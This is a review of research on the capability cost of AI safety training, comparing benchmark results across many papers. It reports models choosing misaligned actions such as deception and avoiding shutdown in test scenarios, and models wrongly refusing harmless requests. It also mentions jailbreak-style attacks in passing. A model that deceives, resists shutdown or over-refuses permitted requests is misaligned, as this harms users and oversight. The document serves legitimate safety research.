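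In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this kind of training made their InstructGPT models worse at some standard language tasks, and they reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text back in. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same year that small models lost performance, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights held steady or improved. Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, model merging, which averages the weights from before and after the training, worked best, but a slight loss remained.

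Since 2025, much of the research has been on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some of the losses reported for these models are far larger.

### The *Safety Tax* experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on worked solutions. They trained all the weights in copies of this model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times. One copy was trained on direct refusals, each preceded by the same short thought. Another was trained on refusals preceded by long reasoning, which came from another team's data set, SafeChain.

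The team measured capability on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, 198 science questions from GPQA and 500 mathematics problems from MATH500. They measured safety by counting how many of 1,000 unseen harmful requests got an answer that a moderation model judged harmful.

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
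| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After direct refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy fell by 30.9 points, to below that of the Qwen model before any reasoning training. This training took ten minutes on eight chips. Training on reasoned refusals halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. For each one-point drop in harmful answers, the model lost about half a point of accuracy with direct refusals and a quarter of a point with reasoned ones.

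The average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MATH500's 500, so a single AIME problem moves it by 1.1 points. If every question counts equally, accuracy falls from 80.5% to 75.3% after training on reasoned refusals, a loss of 5.2 points instead of 7.1. It falls to 43.7% after training on direct refusals.

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model scores lower after safety training. A model trained on the same short thought thousands of times may also stop thinking at length about mathematics, or it may start refusing exam questions. Either would lower the score without any loss of underlying skill.

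Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, this time with GPQA as the only capability test.

| Model | Refusals | GPQA, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Direct | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoned | 55.6% → 54.5% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | Direct | 49.5% → 34.8% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
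| LIMO-32B | Reasoned | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

LIMO-32B lost 8 points after training on reasoned refusals, and its safety on this test did not improve. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, but its safety improved less than it did with direct refusals.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They tested only one training procedure and two data sets, which is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the size of the loss depended so much on the data set.

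Huang and colleagues' result also conflicts with an earlier one. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the reasoned refusals, reported that training on them made two models safer and preserved performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues note that some of those scores rose.

Much of the conflict may come from the choice of models. Jiang's project page lists two that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's output. Another model from the same series wrote the reasoning in SafeChain, so the examples were close to what the models would have written anyway. Huang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the small loss in their own DeepSeek model, which fits the earlier result. They also used only 1,000 SafeChain examples, all plain harmful requests.

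### Changing fewer weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the direct refusals but limited how far training could change the model. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, a matrix can have 5,120 × 13,824 entries, or about 71 million, but with r = 1 its correction has only 18,944 adjustable numbers. The idea comes from earlier evidence that refusal depends on only a few directions inside a model, whereas training all the weights changes most layers in dozens of directions.

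In models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. Reasoning fell slightly for the 14B model on coding and for the 8B model on AIME, and it improved for the 7B model. A LoRA rank of 1 was enough to get these results.

The method did not work for a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that LoRA protects only abilities that depend on many directions in the weights, as they expect reasoning does. Results from Sun and colleagues, whose work on continual learning appeared in the first section, also show that LoRA does not always protect abilities. Before safety training, their Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model scored 64.3% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. After two stages of safety training, it scored 51.9% with full training and 29.4%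 with LoRA.

### Training data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the training data was the problem. Safety examples usually come from another model, so training on them teaches an unfamiliar style as well as refusal. The researchers asked the model they were about to train to restate each chain of thought and each refusal in its own words. If a restatement was rambling or included comments about the task, they kept the original.

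Their model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training it on direct refusals in their original wording cut this to 18.5%, while training it on the same refusals in the model's own words cut it to 48.7%. The average on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original wording and to 96.3% with the rewording. Rewording therefore prevented about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning, but made the model slightly less safe. It helped less with STAR-1, a data set of carefully filtered reasoned refusals, where the loss fell only from 17.1 points to 13.7.

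Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. If so, training a model on 1,000 examples five times may change it much more than safety requires.

### Avoiding conflicting updates

Sun and colleagues change the direction of each training step instead. They use small samples of general data to estimate which changes to the weights would affect general abilities, and remove those changes from each safety update. For example, if a model had two weights and only the first affected general ability, a safety update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). This protects general ability only approximately, because each step also alters which weight changes would affect it.

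The correction restored the Qwen model's IFEval score to 64.0%, almost exactly its original level. But its MMLU score, which had fallen from 73.5% to 72.1% with ordinary safety training, was lower still with the correction, at 70.6%. Training with the correction also took about 60% longer than ordinary fine-tuning in the team's comparison.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues use a similar correction, but only when the safety update would reduce reasoning. They combine it with reinforcement learning that scores whether the model assesses the request's safety, whether its whole response is harmless, whether its reasoning matches its answer, and whether it offers useful help. The training data also include mathematics, code and harmless requests that look dangerous.

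The table shows the tax, which is the average loss of capability in points, calculated from the published scores. A negative tax is a gain. In the first three rows, plain training uses the original wording of the same data set. For gradient projection, plain training is the same two-stage training without the correction. For *SAVeR²*, it is reinforcement learning with a single safety reward.

| Change in method | Starting model | Tax with plain training | Tax with the change |
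|---|---|---|---|
| Own wording, direct refusals | s1.1-7B | 39.3 | 9.1 |
| Own wording, STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Own wording, R1-ACT data set | s1.1-7B | 36.7 | 15.5 |
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Gradient projection | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek distilled 7B | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek distilled 14B | 0.9 | −0.5 |

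The three teams used different tests, so the size of the tax can be compared only between rows from the same team. Matching the wording and projecting the gradients reduced the tax but did not remove it. With *SAVeR²*, the tax averaged close to zero. One AIME problem shifts those averages by 0.7 points, so the last two results could easily have had the opposite sign.

Some individual results got worse, which the average does not show. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and to 47.7% when the training left out the harmless examples. The largest model tested, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU.

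Sun, Liu and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. They prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the total loss is at most a sum of terms that shrink with the square of the step size. The formula contains a constant that nobody knows for a real network, so it can't be converted into a number of benchmark points.

A simpler remedy is to train less of the response. *SAFEPATH* teaches a model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with an eight-token safety reminder and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained. It reports that this reduced harmful responses from an 8B DeepSeek model by up to 90% while maintaining reasoning performance.

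### Reasoning training that lowers safety

The opposite experiment is to train a safe model to reason better and check whether it stays safe. In one such case from Huang and colleagues' figures, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% when the Qwen model was trained to become s1.1-32B.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning (*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, August 2026). The rate of harmful answers to 300 test requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The training brought little measured improvement in reasoning. On GPQA, the 3B model fell from 29.7% to 28.6% and the 7B model rose from 33.3% to 35.7%, and changes on AIME were mostly within the variation between runs.

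The effect is not universal. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases in which safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved, and found none in a 14B Qwen model, a Gemma model, a Ministral model, or the 3B Qwen model trained on a different set of mathematics problems. Some of these models didn't meet the criteria because their reasoning got worse, so their safety may still have fallen.

A simple classifier could still recognise harmful requests from the two affected models' internal activity with 98% accuracy, but the models had stopped acting on that information. The researchers then added a penalty for moving the internal activity away from the direction associated with refusal. Harmful answers fell back to 10.0% and 11.3%, but GPQA scores ended at 25.9% and 31.3%, 2 to 4 points below their starting values. AIME results were mixed.

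In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues measured safety across the released checkpoints of the Olmo 3 family. The table shows the share of harmful requests from two benchmarks that the models answered unsafely.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Direct-answer branch, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
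| Direct-answer branch, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning branch, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning branch, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The reasoning branch ended up less safe than the direct-answer branch, but both were much safer than the base model. The branches also differ in their data and training goals, so Latif and colleagues don't attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

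Another set of Olmo models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on code gave unsafe answers to 25.7% of requests and the one trained on mathematics to 35.1%, both below the base model's 39.0%. But on AILuminate, the mathematics model gave unsafe answers to 39.2%, a higher rate than the base model's. Reasoning training may reduce safety more in a model that has already learned to refuse, because a base model has little of that behavior to lose.

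The training method matters too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) rewarded models for answers that a program could check, instead of training them to imitate worked solutions. It reports better reasoning, with safety unchanged or improved on five adversarial benchmarks. The tests covered 7B and 32B models, two reinforcement learning algorithms, and mathematics and coding tasks.

Lost safety can also be restored with little training data, at least in one case. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. They tried many small random changes to its weights and moved towards those that gave safer and more helpful responses, while keeping the weights close to their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem.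 They ran the training only once, and the same AI judge scored responses in both the training and the main safety test.

### An upper bound on the cost

The capability loss from any one safety-training recipe is an upper bound on the loss needed to reach that level of safety. If training on direct refusals lowers s1.1-7B's score by 39.3 points and rewording the refusals cuts the loss to 9.1, then at least 30.2 of those points didn't have to be lost to reach the reworded version's level of safety.

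Of Xie and colleagues' six versions, the one that lost the fewest points gave safe responses to 96.3% of requests, averaged over three tests. The smallest loss among versions above 98% was 13.7 points, and the only version above 99% lost 39.3. Reaching 99% safety can therefore mean losing more than 9.1 points.

The bound also depends on the safety test. Both versions trained on R1-ACT averaged 98.4% on those three safety tests, yet they gave harmful answers to about 40% of the requests from BeaverTails, the source of Huang and colleagues' test. These versions' tax is therefore not an upper bound for a developer who also needs safe behaviour on BeaverTails.

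### The missing control arm

A model can lose skills because it has been trained on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To separate this from losses caused by safety training in particular, researchers need to train another copy of the same checkpoint for just as long on neutral data in the same style. If the safety data consists of direct refusals, the neutral data could be harmless questions with the same fixed thought and a short helpful answer.

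s1.1-32B lost 7.1 points after training on reasoned refusals. If a neutral copy lost 5 points, forgetting would explain 5 of the 7.1 and the safety content the other 2.1. If the neutral copy lost 7 points, learning to refuse would explain almost none of the loss. Huang and colleagues' main experiment had no neutral copy, so its results fit either case.

Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to the safety data in one comparison, but did not report a model trained on the general examples alone. Adding the general examples weakened the safety training. After both stages, the Qwen model scored 73.2% on a test of refusing harmful requests, compared with 95.5% without them.

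Indirect evidence suggests that forgetting causes a large part of the capability loss from safety training. Rewording the refusals without changing their content removed most of the loss. When Zhu and colleagues trained the Ministral model on harmless reasoning problems, its reasoning got substantially worse, even though the data contained no refusals.

Forgetting can also explain losses of safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on school mathematics, after which 66.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Two methods that use stored examples to preserve earlier learning kept that rate below 2% and reduced performance on the new task by less than 2 points. If preserving earlier learning protects safety this well, much of the original loss of safety was probably not necessary for learning mathematics.

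*SAVeR²* needs a different control because it adds reasoning practice to the safety training. If the practice raised capability by 3 points and the safety training lowered it by 3, a comparison with the starting model would show no tax. The control should be a copy of the starting model that gets the same reasoning practice without the safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues use this control when they derive the tax of a single training step, but in their main results they compare the finished model with the starting model.

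In the paper's own tests, the 7B model scored lower when safety training left out the reasoning data. It scored 92.8% on MATH500 and 39.8% on LiveCodeBench before any safety training, 93.1% and 33.7% after the full method, and 90.6% and 30.1% after the method without reasoning data.

### From small open models to the largest

Most of these experiments use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Bai and colleagues' 2022 results suggest that the capability loss might disappear in larger models, but the newer evidence shows no such trend over the sizes tested. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary supervised safety training lowered IFEval scores by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points in Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The only very large case is *SAVeR²* on the 671B model, and its published capability comparison uses only MMLU.

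Leading developers may also train differently from Huang and colleagues, who add brief training on refusals at the end and call their pipeline a simplified version of real practice. They quote DeepSeek's description of R1's final training stage, which aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. A developer that combines safety and reasoning training in this way could lose much less capability than an academic experiment finds, or gains from the extra reasoning training could hide the loss.

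### What developers publish

Developers could settle much of this by publishing scores from before and after safety training. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls for both, though for dangerous capabilities such as knowledge of chemical weapons. Scores from before the safeguards are added show how much harm a model could do if someone bypassed them, and scores from after show whether the safeguards work. The paper's review covers models current in early 2025.

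| Developer and model | Tests before safeguards | Tests after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on "low-refusal" versions | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

Meta said only that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users from Llama 3.1.

Even complete reports of this kind would not show the alignment tax, because safeguards are meant to lower a model's scores on requests for help with weapons. To measure the tax, a developer would have to run ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and science on both the safeguarded model and the checkpoint from which its safety training began. A "low-refusal" model might instead be a separate version with its own training, and Bowen and colleagues note that Anthropic did not clearly define the term.

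Outsiders usually can't run this comparison. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the unprotected versions of the four commercial models in their case study, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They recommend that government institutes get access to the unprotected versions under strict security. Olmo 3 is an exception because its checkpoints are public, so a researcher could add capability tests to the safety tests Latif and colleagues have already run.

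## Parallel training runs that differ only in safety

A before-and-after test can't separate the effect of safety content from that of extra training unless a copy of the model is trained for just as long on neutral content. Researchers can include that control from the start by training several versions of a model in parallel, called arms, as in a medical trial. The arms share the same architecture, amount of compute and other data, and differ only in one safety ingredient or its amount.

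This controlled ablation is the closest AI research comes to a randomised trial, because the researcher decides which training run gets the safety intervention. The researcher can also introduce the intervention at any stage, including the first day of pretraining.

Two runs of the same recipe still end with slightly different scores by chance, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order. A trial with hundreds of patients averages out these differences, but most of these experiments have one run per arm because runs are expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) reports about 20,000 H100 chip-hours for each of its runs, which would cost $40,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed for Olmo 3.

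### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

The team behind *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. The four arms differed in what they read about AI:

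- One arm read the text unfiltered.
- For another, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, mostly discussion of AI, and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap.
- The last two read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. In one arm these showed AI systems choosing the aligned action in high-stakes situations, and in the other the misaligned one.

The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios on topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios, and the team held out the other 1,503.

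| Arm | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back scenarios are the better evidence because no documents were written to match them. The advantage also remained after identical post-training. On the covered scenarios, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, versus 9% for the model trained on the aligned examples.

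The next table shows capability after post-training. The averages are calculated from the published scores on seven tests. Two extra versions got the aligned examples only late in training.

| Version | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 49.3% | 53% | 85% | 66% |
| AI discussion removed | 47.9% | 53% | 83% | 65% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 44.7% | 51% | 74% | 55% |
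| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 47.1% | 47% | 83% | 58% |
| Aligned examples in a short final stage | 47.4% | 47% | 83% | 63% |

The paper calls the effect marginal and puts the largest loss at 4 points. This understates the loss for one version, which dropped 4.6 points on average and 11 points each on ARC Easy (school science) and PIQA (physical common sense). The team suggests that the original web text had been tuned to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores, and that a different data order may have contributed.

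The arm with misaligned examples could help test the first explanation. It was trained on as much synthetic text as the aligned arm, but with the opposite message, so a similar drop in capability would suggest that synthetic text in general was the cause. The paper's main capability comparison omits this arm.

Much of the loss may also be avoidable. The version that added the examples only in a short final stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text and lost 1.9 points on average. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that had the examples throughout. However, both late versions lost 6 points on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that MMLU scores remained largely consistent.

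### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". Their mild filter passed those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones it classified as hazardous. They tried each filter in pretraining and in the final stage of training.

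| Filter in pretraining / final stage | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Average of four general tests | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Strict / strict | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| Strict / mild | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Mild / mild | 35.3% | 43.9% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Mild / strict | 36.8% | 43.2% | 56.2% | 58.7% |

Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous biology test, so the filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's score above chance. On a harder version that kept models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models scored close to chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology text, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

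Three of the four filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, mostly because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores ranged from 47% to 54%, and removing biology documents is unlikely to raise them. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models' averages range from 0.8 points below the unfiltered model's to 0.2 points above it.

An average across subjects could easily miss damage to a model's knowledge of harmless biology. High-school and college biology are two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a filter that lowered both scores by 20 points would lower the overall average by only 0.7. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested those two subjects separately, and describe the effects on general capability as minor. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because the questions overlap too much with the hazardous ones. But a virologist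 would call that knowledge a capability, and removing it both raises the safety score and lowers the score on a virology exam.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, using models with 135 million weights. One filter removed only the texts that start from a harmful outcome and name a drug that causes it. Attacks still extracted such answers about 31% of the time, because the model had been trained on texts saying which harms each drug causes and could reverse those facts. A wider filter removed every mention of harmful outcomes and nearly eliminated successful attacks, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of those questions were about side effects, which patients have good reason to ask about. A test without them would probably have shown a much smaller loss.

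### Safety lessons in the pretraining text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rated web text for harmfulness and then added safety measures one at a time to models with 1.7 billion weights. All the models then received the same kind of safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks | Average of nine capability tests |
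|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only the most harmless text | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% | not listed |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Successful attacks fell by almost half from the first row to the last, with no visible loss of capability. But three of the nine tests could hardly have shown a loss, because the model trained on raw text had little skill in those areas to begin with. It scored 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, 18.8% on a common-sense test where guessing gives 20%, and 7.0% on school mathematics. The capability table also leaves out the version that produced the paper's headline result, 8.4% successful attacks. That version marks harmful text with a special tag.

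Li and colleagues tested a different safety method in their main experiment, also on a model with 1.7 billion weights. After every hundred words or so of pretraining text, they inserted a short verdict on whether the passage was safe. They ended the document after an unsafe verdict so that the model would learn to stop. They compared versions trained with verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows how often each version complied with a harmful request when the attacker had written the first few words of its answer.

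| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining with verdicts | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Using verdicts only in pretraining did not reduce failures under this attack, but when post-training also used them, adding them to pretraining more than halved the remaining failures. The average score on six general tests was 47.6% with no verdicts and 46.8% with verdicts in both stages, while instruction following improved slightly. Without capability scores for the other two versions, we can't tell which stage accounts for the 0.8-point difference, if it is real.

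The same capability table shows why parallel runs need equal training budgets. SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, scored 51.7%, 4 points above the model without verdicts. This is probably because SafeLM had trained on six times as many tokens.

### Refusals and safe completions

Parallel runs can also compare two methods of safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One learned to either comply or refuse. The other learned to give as much help as safety rules allowed, with the reward

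r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. A complete but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The amount of safety training and everything else in the recipe stayed the same.

Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, with ties in the rest. The refusal model was therefore inside the frontier on these prompts, since the same amount of safety training could make it more helpful without making it less safe. Safe-completion training differs from moving a refusal threshold because it gives the model a third option between complying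 and refusing.

The main experiments measure helpfulness on safety-related prompts and don't test mathematics, coding or science. Both versions also had safety training, so the comparison can't show how much capability either lost to it.

### Dose and response

With several doses of one ingredient, researchers can see where a loss of capability begins. The figures below are invented.

| Safety examples | Safety | Capability |
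|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 20,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 40,000 | 88 | 78 |
| 80,000 | 91 | 73 |

Up to 20,000 examples, each model is safer than the one before and just as capable, so a developer using fewer examples could have made the model safer without losing capability. Beyond that, the next 8 points of safety lower capability by 2 points, and the last 3 lower it by 5. This decline suggests that the recipe is near its own frontier, though a better recipe might reach a higher level of safety before capability starts to fall.

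An experiment with only two arms can't show how many safety examples a model can train on before its capability starts to fall. A team that compared 0 and 20,000 examples would report no loss, while a team that compared 0 and 80,000 would report a loss of 7 points.

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind at Meta. The team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose markedly, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. The team attributed the flat helpfulness score to already having plenty of helpfulness data. Both scores came from models trained on human preferences.

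Wrong refusals, however, rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". On ordinary prompts they stayed at or below 0.05%. The flat helpfulness curve was therefore partly due to averaging over prompts that rarely triggered the problem. Neither measure tests skill. The run with the most safety training also used about 11% more training data than the run with the least, so the experiment did not hold the training budget fixed.

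*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion weights needed a larger share of safety data than models with 70 billion to become about equally safe. A bend in the curve for a small model may therefore come at a different share of safety data for a large one.

### How small a loss could these experiments detect?

Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe have average scores with a standard deviation of σ. With n runs in each of two arms, chance alone will usually keep the difference between the arms within

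±2.8σ/√n.

None of the pretraining experiments reports repeated runs from which to estimate σ, and *Alignment Pretraining* says that limited resources prevented them. The four-test averages of the five models in *Deep Ignorance* give a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, or 0.4 without LAMBADA. If all of that variation were noise, a comparison of two single runs would have a margin of about 2.7 points with LAMBADA and 1.1 without it. The filters may have caused some of the variation, in which case the noise would be smaller.

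These margins are only a guide to the other experiments, which used different tests and sometimes smaller models. They suggest that the 0.8-point loss with safety verdicts could easily be chance, and that the flat result in *Safety Pretraining* could hide a loss of a point or more. The 4.6-point loss in *Alignment Pretraining* is harder to attribute to chance. The paper cites research finding that training is surprisingly stable across random seeds, and if that holds here, chance is a weaker explanation.

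If σ is 1.0, a team would need about 16 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1 point. At $40,000 each, the 32 runs would cost about $1.3 million. If σ is 0.4, three or four runs per arm would be enough and would cost $240,000 to $320,000 in total. Choosing stable tests in advance could therefore save more than $900,000.

Ingredients added late in training take much less compute to study. The short final stage in *Alignment Pretraining* used 1 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a full run, so a team could repeat it many times from one checkpoint. This would measure how much results vary by chance in the final stage, but not the chance variation from pretraining, which all the copies share.

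### From one ingredient to safety as a whole

Results for one ingredient don't always carry over to another. Filtering made models more resistant to attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but training on only the most harmless text made them less resistant in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may have to see examples of it to learn to avoid it.

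Each experiment also mainly measures the kind of safety its ingredient targets. The aligned examples in *Alignment Pretraining* greatly reduced misaligned choices in written scenarios but did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave more widely.

Losses may add up across ingredients. If a developer used five ingredients that each lowered capability by 0.8 points, the total loss could be 4 points, even though no single experiment of this size would reliably detect the loss from one ingredient. The total could also be smaller if the losses overlapped, or larger if the ingredients interfered with one another. None of these experiments measures the total, which would require comparing a complete safety programme with no safety work at the same budget.

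The pretraining experiments also used small models. Li and colleagues found that the safety benefit of their verdicts persisted in models from 135 million to 4 billion weights, but they compared general capability only in the 1.7-billion-weight models. Even the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Alignment Pretraining* can't handle long tasks with software tools, so the experiments can't show whether safety ingredients would make a model worse at such tasks.
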